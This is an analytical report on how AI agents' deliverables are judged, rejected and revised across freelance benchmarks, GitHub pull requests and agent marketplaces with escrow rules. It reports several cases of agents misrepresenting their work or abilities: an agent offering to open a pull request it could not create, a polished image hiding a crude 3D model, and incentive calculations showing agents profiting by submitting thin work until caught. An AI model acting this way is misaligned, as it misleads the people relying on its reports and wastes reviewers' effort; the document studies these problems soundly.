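The jobs an agent fails tend to be the harder ones, so fresh attempts would have repaired fewer than this calculation suggests, perhaps far fewer. For example, if the agent fails a job because it can't search the web, it will fail every time. The feedback may well have produced most of the gain, but the data would look much the same if it had produced very little. In the controlled comparison by Yen and colleagues, fresh attempts repaired about half as many failed criteria as revisions guided by a critic who knew the rubric.

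Grading errors could add to the apparent gain. Yi and colleagues didn't measure how often two freelancers would agree on the same deliverable. Suppose a job has ten required criteria and the grader wrongly fails each one 3% of the time. An adequate deliverable would fail 26% of the time, and many of these deliverables would pass a second grading even if the agent changed nothing. The evaluator who wrote the feedback also grades the revision, and may be inclined to pass a criterion the agent has visibly tried to meet.

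The completion rate also couldn't fall, because the agents retried only failed jobs and the researchers added the newly completed ones to those that had already passed. A revision that fixed one criterion and broke two others counted as another failure. The study doesn't report how often revisions broke criteria that the earlier version had met, so it can't show whether expert feedback avoids the damage that Chen and colleagues found in revised research reports.

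### Why the criteria miss shallow work

The instructions for writing criteria list "Analysis is thorough and insightful" as a bad criterion because it can't be measured, and "Work is of professional quality" as another because it is subjective. Their example of a good criterion is that a report includes five strategic recommendations with a supporting rationale. An agent could meet that criterion with five generic recommendations and a sentence of justification for each.

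The graders were similarly told to judge whether the work complied with the contract and to ignore its quality beyond the stated criteria. A market report that a freelancer found thin would still pass if it included every listed item.

A sample translation job shows how much this can leave out. The client wanted about 1,600 words about airport parking translated into fluent, native Italian. The seven criteria cover the language, the links, the questions at the end, the file type, the formatting, the word count and the material at the top. None of them covers whether the Italian is accurate or reads well. A clumsy translation that met all seven would therefore count as complete, while an elegant one would not if it were in the wrong file format.

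The freelancers may not always have been able to judge such things. The paper thanks eight of them by name, and the researchers split the reviewers into two groups, one for technical jobs and one for everything else, which included translation as well as accounting, admin support, marketing and writing.

Other criteria are too specific. For a medical blog post, the client asked for 500 words and promised to supply the topic later. The criteria call for a particular title about the causes of obesity and mention a length of 621 words, as if someone had written them while looking at a finished post. An agent could write a good post on obesity and fail because it chose another title. Since the agent had the criteria from the start, it could also pass easily by copying the title from them.

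Some of the grading criteria did cover quality. Yi and colleagues used language models to help sort all the criteria into groups. Language quality and formatting made up 6.8% of the criteria and 5.6% of the failures. The structure and updating of financial reports made up 3.4% of the criteria but 7.5% of the failures. The largest group, which covered the required format and content of the deliverable, made up 18% of the criteria and 15% of the failures.

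The experiment therefore mostly tests whether agents can repair incomplete work. The bicycle company's demand for a price table would fit these rules. The criterion that every conclusion in the report has evidence behind it would probably have to be dropped, because a reviewer could hardly check that in two minutes. The results don't show what would happen if an expert sent the report back because the analysis was weak.

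The results also do not show how many deliverables a client would have accepted. Yi and colleagues note that their criteria leave out taste, polish and communication, and Rabinovich acknowledges that a completed job may not be as good as what a human professional delivered.

### How far first submissions have improved

A second test based on freelance work uses a stricter standard. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, most of them from Upwork freelancers, who also supplied the brief, the files and their own finished work. The projects include animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. On average, they took the professionals 28.9 hours and cost $633.

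The researchers first tried a separate rubric for each project but found this inadequate, because a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. They switched to an overall judgement by three evaluators, who compare the agent's work with the professional's and assess whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned work. The majority decides, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

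GPT-5 scored 1.7% on this test and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.8%, although both completed nearly 20% of the UpBench jobs on the first attempt. This test's projects are much harder and the tools differed, so its stricter standard explains only part of the gap.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the projects failed, so much of that agreement could be chance. Two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time.

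In their written reasons, they described 35.7% of the deliverables as incomplete and 45.6% as poor in quality, and some as both. A check for missing parts would therefore have caught only some of the bad work. Poor quality here is broader than shallow work, because it includes flaws a client would notice at once, such as childlike drawings and robotic voice-overs.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page reports a score of 41.3% for that model in November 2026, and scores from 17.9% to 21.3% for the three other models with a score. The best agent's first-pass rate on these projects has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year. The UpBench completion rates, which come from 2025 models without web access,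 are therefore badly out of date as a guide to what agents can do.

AI agents are not yet good enough for a requester to accept their work without inspecting it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Some of the July improvement came from review before submission. The Center for AI Safety added a second agent that inspected each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 a project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. The center says this review improved results but doesn't say by how much. The first submission that human evaluators received could therefore already be a third or fourth draft.

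An AI reviewer still can't replace the human evaluators. The center built an AI judge and set its threshold to match people's verdicts on older models' work, but the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people accepted 6.3%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered every requested part and used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the redesigned bathroom. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, but a client who looked only at the picture would have had no reason to complain.

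### The missing test of revision

In the Remote Labor Index, evaluators judge the agent's work, but no client explains what is wrong with it and the agent can't revise it. The benchmark also leaves out projects that require interaction with the client. Fable 5.2's score therefore doesn't show whether it could have fixed any of the 58.7% of projects it failed if it had received feedback.

If feedback repaired 20% of those failures, about the rate in UpBench, the share of acceptable projects would rise from 41% to 53%. If it repaired half, the share would reach 71%. Newer agents might reach the higher repair rate because they have better tools and may make better use of an expert's comments. But they already complete the easier projects, and failures that remain after an internal critic's review may be harder to fix.

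Upwork promised to refresh its index with new jobs, but in August 2026 the page still showed the original 322. Its other publications that year mostly covered different subjects. A skills report, as summarised in Lewis Silkin's *in demand skills 2026* (2026), repeats that agents do better with human input and better still with several rounds of it. The evidence for the second round comes from the few extra attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, since the figures for the other two agents are predictions. Upwork (2026) surveyed 2,400 American knowledge workers for its Future Workforce Index. A joint study with OpenAI, described in OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, examines how AI is changing the demand for freelancers.

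Upwork could repeat the experiment with few changes. It could give current agents the same failed jobs twice, once with the expert's feedback and once with only an instruction to try again, and have graders score the results without knowing which ones followed feedback. To learn about shallow work, it would also have to ask the graders whether they would pay for the results.

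## Rejection and revision of code written by AI agents

Open-source software projects do much of their quality control in public. A contributor proposes a change by opening a pull request, a page that shows the edited lines beside the old ones and lets people comment on them. The project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, can discuss the change, ask for revisions, merge it into the project, or close the pull request without merging. The contributor revises by adding commits, which are saved sets of edits, and many projects run automated tests on each new version. GitHub hosts many of these projects and keeps the versions, test results and comments, so researchers can study review and revision on a much larger scale than they could in an experiment.

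*Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a sample from AIDev, a collection of 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened between January and August 2025. Most other studies on the subject use the same collection, so the results describe agents that are now more than a year old.

Unlike commissioned work, these pull requests may contain changes the maintainers never asked for. A stranger can have an agent write the code and leave the maintainers to review it. In other cases, the maintainer who gave the agent the task also merges the result, perhaps without writing any comments.

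### Acceptance and revision of Claude Code's work

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, compared 567 pull requests that developers made using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to 567 that the same developers made without it. The study covers only that agent, in its first two months, across 157 projects.

| | With Claude Code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 475 (83.8%) | 516 (91.0%) |
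| Merged after a single commit, as a share of those merged | 261 (54.9%) | 302 (58.5%) |
| Merged after a single commit, as a share of all | 46% | 53% |
| Extra commits where there was a revision (median) | 2 | 2 |
| Lines changed in the revision, relative to the first version (median) | 94% | 121% |

The difference in merge rates is statistically significant, but the differences in how often and how much people revised the merged work are not. In both groups, a typical revision changed about as many lines as the original submission.

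The 46% is the closest figure here to a first-pass rate, but it is rough. Contributors often spot their own mistakes, so a second commit may not have been requested by a reviewer. A pull request with a single commit may have been merged without anyone inspecting it, and half of the merged Claude Code pull requests took about 75 minutes or less to merge.

Watanabe and colleagues also read the 214 revisions to Claude Code's merged work. Of these, 48% fixed bugs, 29% updated documentation, 27% restructured the code, 23% corrected its style and 16% added or changed tests. Some revisions filled obvious gaps, such as missing tests for a graphics feature that the agent had added support for. Others fixed faults that were harder to see, such as code that logged a warning and carried on after an error that should have stopped the program.

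Claude was named as a co-author on only 34% of the revision commits. People may have left Claude's name off some of the others, but they probably did much of the repair themselves. A merged pull request is therefore often the joint work of an agent and a person, so a merge doesn't necessarily mean that the agent responded well to feedback.

### Why maintainers closed agents' pull requests

In five studies, researchers read samples of rejected pull requests to find out what went wrong. One is by Watanabe and colleagues and another by Nakashima and colleagues. The other three are *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh, 2026), *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) and *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026). The last column of the table combines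 each study's categories for bad code and failed tests.

| Study | Rejections in the sample | No clear reason, or no human review | Bad code or failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 from Claude Code | 64% | 4% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 654: 109 each from five agents and from people | 68% | 2% (agents only) |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 bug fixes from four agents | 49% | 17% |
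| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 from five agents | 38% | 22% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 from five agents | 33% | 36% |

The last four samples all come from AIDev, yet the share of rejections due to bad code or failed tests ranges from 2% to 36%. Most of that variation is probably due to different rules for classifying the reasons for rejection.

Three studies would classify the same rejection differently. If an agent's change fails the project's tests and a maintainer closes it without comment, Nakashima and colleagues would record the reason as "unknown", because they looked for reasons in the review discussion and had no category for failed tests. Ehsani and colleagues would record a test failure, and Peralta and colleagues an agent failure. If nobody looks at a pull request from Devin, an agent that closes its own pull requests after seven idle days, Nakashima and colleagues would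 call it inactive, as they did for 32% of Devin's rejections. Ehsani and colleagues would call it abandoned, and Peralta and colleagues would count it as a workflow problem.

The three headline figures are compatible because they measure different things. Maintainers and contributors left no clear explanation for 67.9% of the rejections, no person engaged meaningfully with 38%, and 35.7% showed visible signs that the agent's work had failed. Peralta and colleagues also excluded smaller projects and pull requests that only bots had reviewed, which would lower their share of unexplained cases.

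The researchers labeled cases with reasonable care. In the Nakashima, Abujadallah and Peralta studies, two people independently labeled every case. Two of Ehsani's colleagues labeled 100 cases together until they agreed closely, then labeled another 250 each. By then, 38 of the 600 pull requests had disappeared from GitHub.

Nakashima and colleagues found no clear explanation for 69.0% of the rejections of agents' work, but the same was true of 62.4% of the rejections of human work.

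### Why a rejection rate says little about quality

The merge rate depends on whether open pull requests are counted. Nakashima and colleagues, who excluded them, found that maintainers had merged 55% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests, while Ehsani and colleagues included them and found a rate of 43%.

The reasons for rejection matter more than the rejection rate when comparing agents. In the collection that Peralta and colleagues sampled from, maintainers or contributors had closed 46% of Devin's pull requests without merging them, and 29% of those by OpenAI's Codex. In the sample, 24% of the Devin rejections showed a visible agent failure, compared with 48% of the Codex rejections. Multiplying the two rates for each agent suggests that about 11% of all Devin's pull requests and 14% of Codex's ended in a visible failure, a much smaller gap than the one between their rejection rates. The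 samples are too small to rank the agents on these estimates, and either agent's unexplained rejections could hide more failures.

Many of the other rejections had little to do with the work. Ehsani and colleagues found that 23% of the 600 pull requests they examined duplicated another one. Some people had only been trying out an agent, and one wrote that the change was "Just an experiment to see how copilot would handle this". *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) covers cases that would distort a rejection rate in another way. The stated reasons include failed builds and breaches of a project's AI policy, but some maintainers gave no reason except that the code looked AI-made. They closed most of these pull requests without any comment or review.

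A low rejection rate also does not show that the work passed an inspection. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests and only AI reviews on another 23%. The remaining 16% had some human review. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026), which counts comments differently, reports that 22% of agent pull requests received reviewer feedback.

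These figures are low partly because of the projects agents work in. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, Duma and colleagues found that 29% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the people's had no review. Human reviewers took part in 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's, so they didn't neglect the agents' work. But about 26% of their comments on agents' work were commands to an AI tool, compared with 2% on people's work. Duma and colleagues don't count these commands as evaluation, but a command to fix a specific fault is effectively a request for changes.

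Human review seems to be less common where automation is heaviest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of AI developers and other large organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor. For "fleet operators", the 42 contributors who merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, the human review rate fell below 30%.

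### What happened when reviewers gave feedback

Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests written by AI agents and found only 28 (7.7%) in which a reviewer asked for a change and the agent made it. In another 28, the reviewers made the correction themselves. Almost all the rest were merged with no visible feedback. Copilot wrote 13 of the 28 pull requests that the agent revised on request, though it wrote only 49 of the 364 overall. None of the 167 written by Codex were revised this way.

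When reviewers intervened, they mostly dealt with missing tests, test settings and the project's conventions, and only occasionally with what the code was supposed to do. A checklist could reveal most of these gaps. Peralta and colleagues looked for loops of feedback and revision only in merged pull requests. Nobody can calculate a repair rate from their counts, because that would also require the number of pull requests that failed after feedback and revision.

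Specific feedback seems to matter more than the number of exchanges. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) includes a close reading of 60 agent pull requests. Exchanges succeeded when reviewers gave concrete feedback and agents made targeted revisions, but more rounds alone didn't help. Ehsani and colleagues similarly found almost no difference in the number of review comments between merged and unmerged work. Reviewers may give their most specific comments to changes they already want, so this evidence is weaker than the controlled experiments on feedback.

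Agents sometimes ignored or misread what reviewers told them. Ehsani and colleagues gave this as the main reason for 9 (3%) of the 334 rejections that people had engaged with. It may have contributed to others, because they assigned only one reason to each rejection.

One widely repeated figure is that AI-written code takes 11.8% more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure from *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 278,790 conversations from 300 projects, each attached to particular lines of code. Only 6,519 of these, about 2%, began with a person reviewing an agent's code. Most of the rest involved people or AI tools reviewing human work.

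The "rounds" are comments. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so 11.8% more is about 1.97, or one extra comment for every five conversations. Zhong and colleagues identified agents by their accounts, so code that an agent wrote and a person submitted would count as human-written. Their data do show a difference, but it is small and doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading.

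In the same study, 47.6% of the conversations about human-written code ended after the reviewer's opening comments with a related change that maintainers merged, compared with 17.5% for agents' code. Two thirds of the conversations about agents' code continued past that point, so the lower figure doesn't show that agents ignored most of the feedback. Among the third that stopped there, about half ended with such a change, similar to the share for human-written code.

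Some of the extra comments came from agents offering to do things they couldn't. In one exchange, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work to a separate pull request, and the agent agreed to create one. When the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it couldn't create pull requests. The reviewer eventually asked to be told "before you offer to do something that you cannot do".

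Reviewers also asked agents fewer questions. They began 31% of reviews of human-written code with a request for explanation, compared with 17% of reviews of agents' code. This could make shallow work harder to detect, since asking why the author made a choice is a good way to find out whether there was a reason for it.

### The cost to maintainers

An agent can produce a code change in minutes, but the maintainer still has to understand it. In a survey, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 code reviewers from 31 countries when they would spend time on AI-written pull requests. Most wouldn't reject a pull request just because AI wrote it. They wanted a limited change with a reason that fitted the project, checks beyond the automated tests, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code after it was merged.

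If those things are missing, the reviewer has to supply them. Rahman and colleagues call this "reviewability debt". It is separate from correctness, since a correct change with no explanation can take longer to review than a flawed one whose author explained its purpose and weak points. The survey relies on reviewers' own accounts, some of them about hypothetical cases, so it doesn't measure how much time anyone lost.

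Comment counts give a rough idea of the effort that review takes. Abujadallah and colleagues found that maintainers and contributors had rejected 46% of the bug fixes by four agents, and that a rejected fix typically drew two comments, about as many as a merged one. A comment is useful if it keeps a bad change out of the project, so the researchers go too far in regarding the comments on rejected fixes as wasted. Their criticism does apply to the time spent on duplicates and abandoned experiments.

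Larger pull requests add to the burden of review. Kraishan (2026) reports in *Not All Agents Are Equal* that Claude Code's pull requests typically changed 495 lines, compared with 61 to 96 for the other four agents. Claude Code's pull requests waited a median of 12.6 hours for a first human review, compared with one to four hours for the others.

Projects have begun to protect their reviewers' time, partly because of mass submissions by bounty hunters and others. Hora and Robbes, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted work, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose the AI's part. A requester inside a company can impose the same conditions on whoever runs the agent, and has a better chance of enforcing them.

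### Code that passes the tests but not the maintainer

Maintainers usually see code after the tests have run. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three well-known Python projects review 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the tests. The changes came from five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, and addressed problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software faults.

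The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They decided whether they would merge it or ask for revisions, and gave their main reason. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already merged.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human fixes. If the original merge shows that a fix was adequate, their false rejection rate was 32%, compared with 10% or less in the experiments with non-expert reviewers. Some of these rejections may reflect stricter standards today, and the maintainers couldn't run the tests themselves. They rated about 85% of the human fixes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were over minor problems.

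METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose work maintainers accepted 34% of the time would therefore score 50%. Even after that adjustment, METR estimates that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected changes for three main reasons. All the changes had passed the tests, but some didn't solve the problem, some broke other parts of the program, and some worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The tests served as acceptance criteria, but maintainers who knew what the code was for could see problems the tests didn't detect. METR asked the maintainers not to count missing tests against the changes, which favored the models in the comparison.

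METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas the human developers had usually revised their code after review. Sending the rejected changes back to the agents with the maintainers' comments would directly measure how often they can fix them, but nobody has done this yet. Newer models may also do better on the first attempt. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of the improvement was in code quality.

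Tests can also fail sound work. The maintainers looked at changes for 27 problems that had failed the tests, and found a valid solution to one of them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write a test to check one particular fix, so it can fail a different solution that works just as well. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) lists failing tests and incomplete fixes among the common obstacles to merging agents' bug fixes. A requester should check whether the test or the fix is at fault before sending the work back.

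### Defects that survive review

Reviewers also miss problems. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 4,505 merged agent pull requests for 30 days, looking for later pull requests that fixed something in the same files. They then used a model to judge whether each fix corrected the earlier change. In a manual check, about 90% of the fixes the model identified had done so.

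By this measure, 4.5% of the agents' merged changes needed a repair within a month. Over a shorter period that allows a comparison, the rates were 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The true rates are probably higher for both, since some faults take more than a month to surface and some repairs are in other files. The agent that wrote the original change also wrote the repair in 70% of the repairs to agents' work.

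Kraishan counted reversals, in which someone undoes a change, and reached a more favourable result. Within 90 days, 6.1% of Codex's merged pull requests had been reversed, compared with 14.5% of Devin's and 11.5% of people's. The other three agents were close to the human rate. Codex had the lowest reversal rate, but it had the highest repair rate in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues.

Differences in method may explain the conflict. Kraishan looked for reversals in the file that each pull request had changed most, so the count could include reversals of other changes to a frequently edited file. Kraishan also compared Codex's work across all projects with human work in only some of them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked each repair individually and compared agents with people inside the same projects. Their study is therefore better evidence on whether agents' merged work has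 more defects, though the difference they found is modest.

We can't tell from these records whether more review leads to fewer defects. Across all projects, the agents' changes that later needed repair had received slightly less review, but within a project they had received more review comments. This is probably because difficult changes get more comments and also contain more faults. The clearest warning sign was the number of commits before merging. A change with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of a later repair. A requester might therefore inspect work more closely if it needed many revisions before acceptance.

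Some weaknesses never cause a visible failure. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automatic quality scanner on 1,210 agent-written bug fixes that projects had merged. The scanner found many new "code smells", signs of poor design that make later work harder, and a smaller number of serious bugs. Larger changes had more of both.

### How far this applies to reports and designs

METR's result is the most likely to carry over to other kinds of work. Experts rejected about half of the work that had passed every automated check, and a report or an architectural design usually has fewer such checks to pass. Software can confirm that a design has no overlapping walls or that a report's links work, but it can't assess the quality of either.

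The merge rates are a poor guide outside software. Tests filter out many bad changes before review, and agents can run the tests and correct their work before submitting it. A maintainer also knows the program being changed far better than the bicycle company's manager knows the Danish market.

Light review is also less risky for software. If a merged change causes trouble, users may report it within days, and a maintainer can often undo it in minutes. If the sales forecast is wrong, the company may find out only after it has ordered 500 bikes, and even then it may blame the weather instead of the forecast. Much of the safety in accepting most code after a quick look comes from tests and the ability to undo changes, and a requester who copies this habit for other work may have neither.

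Silent rejection should be easier for the company to avoid. It commissioned the report, so it has good reason to explain what is wrong with it, whereas a volunteer maintainer has no obligation to explain a rejection to a stranger's agent. If the company records its explanations, it can also tell a bad agent from a badly chosen task, which researchers couldn't do for much of the work on GitHub.

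## Payment and deadline rules, and how agents and requesters respond to them

On a marketplace, the decision to accept or reject work also determines who gets the money, which gives both sides a reason to cheat. By contrast, a maintainer who closes a stranger's pull request usually owes them nothing.

Suppose the bicycle company buys its market report for $100. If the company pays in advance, the agent's operator (the person or company that runs the agent and collects its earnings) can deliver a worthless report and keep the money. If the company pays afterwards, it can take the report and refuse to pay. Under escrow, a third party or a program holds the $100 until someone accepts or rejects the report. The money goes to the operator if the report is accepted, and usually back to the company if it is rejected.

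Escrow ensures that the money is available, but whether the payment decision is right depends on who makes it and what happens if nobody does.

### Who decides, and what silence does

*ERC-8183*, by Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), is a draft standard for escrow on Ethereum, a shared digital ledger that can also run programs. The requester deposits the money and names an evaluator, who alone can accept or reject the submitted work. The evaluator can be an outsider, a program or the requester, and doesn't have to give a reason for the decision. Rejection returns the money and permanently closes the job, and the standard has no step for revision. If the evaluator hasn't decided by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the requester.

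Moltlaunch, a marketplace for hiring AI agents, has almost the opposite rules. A dissatisfied requester can send the work back with a reason as many times as they like, and each revision request resets a 24-hour timer. If the requester doesn't respond to a submission within 24 hours, Moltlaunch pays the agent.

According to NEAR Agent Market's *Agent Market Skill*, a dispute opens automatically, without a deposit, when a requester hasn't reviewed a submission within 24 hours. Claw Earn (2026), where people and agents can hire each other, allows one revision and requires a written comment with every decision, though a rejection comment needs only eight characters. Dealwork.ai, which lists both AI agents and human freelancers, allows up to ten rounds of revision.

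| System | Who decides | Reasons | Revisions | If the requester stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8183 | The evaluator, who may be the requester | Optional | None | The requester gets a refund after the deadline |
| Moltlaunch | The requester, or administrators in a dispute | Given with each revision request | Unlimited | The agent gets paid after 24 hours |
| NEAR Agent Market | The requester, or a resolver in a dispute | Given with each request for changes | No stated limit | A dispute opens after 24 hours |
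| Claw Earn | The requester | Required | One | The agent gets paid after a time limit |

*Create*, a job page on NEAR Agent Market, shows an automatic dispute going badly. The requester wanted a list of at least 100 resources for developers and put 5 NEAR, the platform's currency, into escrow. The system opened a dispute because nobody had reviewed the agent's submission within 24 hours. An account with the same shortened ID as the requester's ruled "Redo", so the requester seems to have judged a dispute about its own failure to review the work. Three days later, the requester told the agent that no deliverable had arrived and threatened to cancel the job, though it may have meant the redone version.

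An account with the same shortened ID posted NEAR Agent Market's *Build* (2026), which relists a job because the requester rejected the previous agent's work. The listing gives no reason for the rejection. It includes claims of more than 600 jobs awarded and more than 50 completed, but these numbers don't give a completion rate because some of the awarded jobs may still be in progress.

Marketplaces publish their rules, but data on outcomes are scarce. The available job pages are too few to establish how often requesters reject work, how often agents repair it or who wins disputes. The claims about incentives below are therefore mostly inferred from the rules, with experimental evidence where it exists.

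### When thin work pays

The company sees the report but not how much work went into it. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyses this as a problem of hidden choices. The agent chooses which model to use and how much computation to spend, and the payer can't observe either, so the payment rule has to make the better choice worth its cost. The main analysis assumes that checking the result is free, but checking a market report isn't, so a thin one has a fair chance of passing.

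A rough calculation shows how much the rules matter. Suppose the manager does as well as the reviewers in one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiments, who rejected 52% of the wrong answers and 8% of the right ones. A thin report then passes 48% of the time and a thorough one passes 92% of the time. If rejection is final, thorough work pays when

(0.92 − 0.48) × (price + stake) > cost of the extra work

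The stake is a deposit that the agent loses if the requester rejects the work. With a price of $100 and no stake, it is worth it for the agent to spend up to $44 on extra research to be thorough.

If one revision is allowed, the agent can submit the thin report and do the missing research only if the manager objects. It then gets paid 96% of the time (48% on the first submission, plus 92% of the remaining 52%), compared with 99% for an agent that was thorough from the start. The thorough agent earns $3.52 more on average before research costs, but the agent that waits avoids the extra research 48% of the time. Being thorough from the start now pays only if the research costs less than about $7.

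| Agent's stake | Most that thorough work can cost and still pay, with no revision | The same, with one revision |
|---|---|---|
| None | $44 | $7 |
| $10 | $48 | $8 |
| $30 | $57 | $10 |

The calculation assumes that the operator cares only about this job, though real operators may want repeat business. It also assumes that the manager inspects the revision as well as the original, and that an agent whose sound report is rejected resubmits it unchanged at no cost. Still, the example shows why a right to revise, which helps honest agents correct their mistakes, also rewards agents for leaving mistakes in place until someone notices them.

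Better inspection changes the result far more than a stake does. If the manager caught 90% of thin reports, thorough work would pay off for the agent if it cost up to about $66, with one revision allowed and no stake.

Claw Earn uses stakes like those in the table. An agent stakes 30% of the price on its first job, 20% on each of the next two and normally 10% after that. If the requester rejects the work, the platform keeps the stake, so a requester can't profit by collecting stakes. But an honest agent also loses its stake when a requester wrongly rejects its work. At a false rejection rate of 8%, a $30 stake costs a thorough agent an average of $2.40 a job.

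Another way to protect honest agents is to guarantee part of the payment. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built an experimental market in which 25 AI agents hire, judge and pay one another. The hiring agent must pay half the agreed price, and after inspecting the work it decides how much of the rest to pay. This limits what a good worker can lose, but it also guarantees half the price to a careless one. In the example without revision or a stake, guaranteeing half the price would cut the reward for thoroughness from $44 to $22.

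Liu and colleagues found that trade in this market could create value even while payment problems persisted. They define the false-dispute rate as the share of objectively sound work for which the hiring agent pays less than 95% of the agreed price. It is similar to a false rejection rate, but it also counts underpayment. The rate would be hard to calculate in a real marketplace because the rejected work would need an independent check.

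AI agents may also prefer enforceable contracts when they do the hiring. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which models hiring other models favoured setting an enforceable incentive over relying on trust or promising a bonus.

### Why reputation is a weak restraint

Reputation could discourage thin work even when it gets past the manager, if the company later discovers the problem and warns others. Crapis and colleagues leave reputation to a companion standard, ERC-8004, which records clients' ratings of agents on the same kind of public ledger.

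Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined every rating recorded under ERC-8004 on three such ledgers up to May 2026. Depending on the ledger, they flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as accounts acting together under false identities. Without those reviewers' ratings, 16%, 78% and 87% of the rated agents on the three ledgers had no valid feedback left. Faking a rating typically cost between a quarter of a cent and six cents.

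These figures describe the first months of a system that anyone can join. A company that keeps its own records, or a marketplace that accepts ratings only from paying customers, should have fewer fake ratings. But real customers can rate only what they notice, so those who rate a report on the day it is delivered may give a high rating to one that reads well but has little substance.

### Rejecting good work

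Under ERC-8183, the bicycle company could name itself as evaluator, read a good report, reject it and get its $100 back. It could also get the refund by doing nothing until the deadline. A contributor to the *ERC-8183* forum thread notes that an honest agent has no recourse when the requester does this. The contributor considers this a reasonable choice for a minimal standard but thinks the standard should acknowledge it.

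Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk faced this problem long before AI agents did. A requester could reject a worker's answers, pay nothing and still keep them. Each rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, which other requesters used to screen applicants, so one careless or dishonest requester could keep a worker from getting future jobs. Workers responded by rating requesters on Turkopticon, an independent site, for fairness in approving and rejecting work, among other things. The ratings warned other workers, but they couldn't reverse a rejection or show what share of rejections were unfair.

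Claw Earn locks 70% of the refund when a requester rejects work, unless the requester counts as trusted. To become trusted, a requester must approve at least three jobs, by three different workers, for a total of at least $100 in a digital currency tied to the dollar. If the bicycle company rejected its first $100 report, it would get $30 back immediately, ignoring fees. To release the other $70, it would have to approve at least $140 of later work by different workers and give them four or five stars. If it didn't do this in time, the platform would keep the $70.

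This makes rejecting work equally expensive whether the work is good or bad. A company with $70 locked up has a strong reason to accept the next thin report and give it four stars. The rule therefore probably reduces false rejections but increases false acceptances and inflates ratings. Since reviewers in experiments already accept bad work far more often than they reject good work, the rule could easily do more harm than good.

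Outside judges can restrain unfair rejection without penalising every rejection. In the forum thread, the developer of one system based on ERC-8183 describes drawing evaluators at random from people who have put down a stake and waited 24 hours. Evaluators who are consistently wrong lose money. This system prevents requesters from judging their own purchases. The random draw also makes it unlikely that an operator could use a second account to approve an empty submission from its own agent and pay itself. It can't rule this out, because two accounts with the same owner look like they belong to different people.

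An outside judge has a disadvantage too. The judge can count the rows in the price table, but may know nothing about cargo bikes or the decision the company has to make.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that the agent put down a stake and that its work count as successful unless the requester challenges it within a set period and puts down a matching sum. A panel of human experts or AI agents decides any challenge that automatic methods can't settle. Errors that surface later still lower the agent's reputation.

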